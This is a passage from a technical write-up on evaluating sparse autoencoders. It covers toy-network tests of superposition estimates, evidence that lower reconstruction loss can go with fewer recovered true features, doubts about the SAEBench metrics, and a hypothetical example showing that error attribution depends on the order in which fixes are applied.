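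Tests on networks with known features give some idea of when an SAE is reliable enough. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* trained 100 toy networks that squeeze 20 features through five neurons, measured superposition directly from their weights, and compared this with estimates based only on SAE outputs. The estimates got worse when the L1 penalty was extreme, when the dictionary was too small for the features, or when it was so large that features split. In a language model, it's hard to tell whether a dictionary is too small or too large.

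Insufficient training can look like superposition too. Bal trained toy networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so no features needed to overlap. When each feature was absent 99 percent of the time, about 82 percent of them appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. At 1,500 steps, the rare features had not occurred often enough for the network to separate them.

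### When lower error does not mean truer features

A fix can lower the error without removing the cause it targets. On Bal's eight-dimensional toy network, the TopK SAEs with the lowest error recovered the fewest true features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it.

| Active latents | Reconstruction loss | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|
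| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

Nine or more active latents can reconstruct almost anything in eight dimensions, so the low loss is weak evidence about the quality of the dictionary. Language models have far more dimensions than active latents, so the effect should be weaker there. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a milder version in SynthSAEBench, where stronger correlations between features raised the explained variance of most SAE designs while slightly reducing how well their latents detected the true features.

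Benchmarks for language-model SAEs may not be precise enough to tell these causes from interference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the quality metrics of SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite. Two of the metrics failed several of his checks at their usual settings. The most reliable one, which trains classifiers on small numbers of latents, still separated variants of the same SAE design poorly. If a fix lowers the FVU by one or two percentage points, these metrics may not show whether the latents got better or worse.

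### A hypothetical error budget

If researchers apply fixes one after another and attribute each drop in error to the corresponding cause, the result depends on the order, because fixing one cause changes how much error the others produce.

In this hypothetical example, every activation is a sum of 100 equally strong features with random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The SAE has latents for 80 of the active features and none for the other 20. Its encoder selects the right 80 latents but uses plain dot products as their values. The two available fixes are refitting, which gives the active latents their best values, and widening, which adds the 20 missing latents and raises L0 from 80 to 100.

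| | Refit first, then widen | Widen first, then refit |
|---|---|---|
| FVU at the start | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| FVU after one fix | 18.4% | 10.9% |
| FVU after both fixes | 0% | 0% |
| Share of error attributed to wrong values | 27% | 43% |
| Share of error attributed to missing latents | 73% | 57% |

Both columns have the same start and end, but the share attributed to wrong values rises from 27 to 43 percent when widening comes first. The 20 added latents and the other 80 cause crosstalk in each other, so there are more errors for refitting to correct.

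Neither share equals the interference error. If the same features had orthogonal directions and 20 of them still had no latent, the FVU would be 20 percent. The interference error at the start is therefore 5.3 percentage points, but refitting removes 6.9. The extra 1.6 points come from the missing features, which overlap slightly with the active latents, so refitting can reconstruct a small part of them.

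One can average each fix's effect over all possible orders of applying the fixes, as the Shapley value in game theory does. This would attribute 8.9 percentage points to wrong values and 16.4 to missing latents. With six fixes, it requires measuring the error for all 64 combinations. An alternative that needs fewer measurements is to report how much each fix helps when applied alone and when applied after all the others. If the two figures for a fix differ greatly, the cause it addresses has no well-defined share of the error.

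The accounting rule also affects published results. When Engels and colleagues divide the error of their layer-20 SAEs into parts, they count only the drop in nonlinear FVU from gradient pursuit as encoder error, and that drop is close to zero. Gradient pursuit lowered the total FVU more clearly, so a breakdown based on total FVU would assign more of the error to the encoder and less to the linear part.
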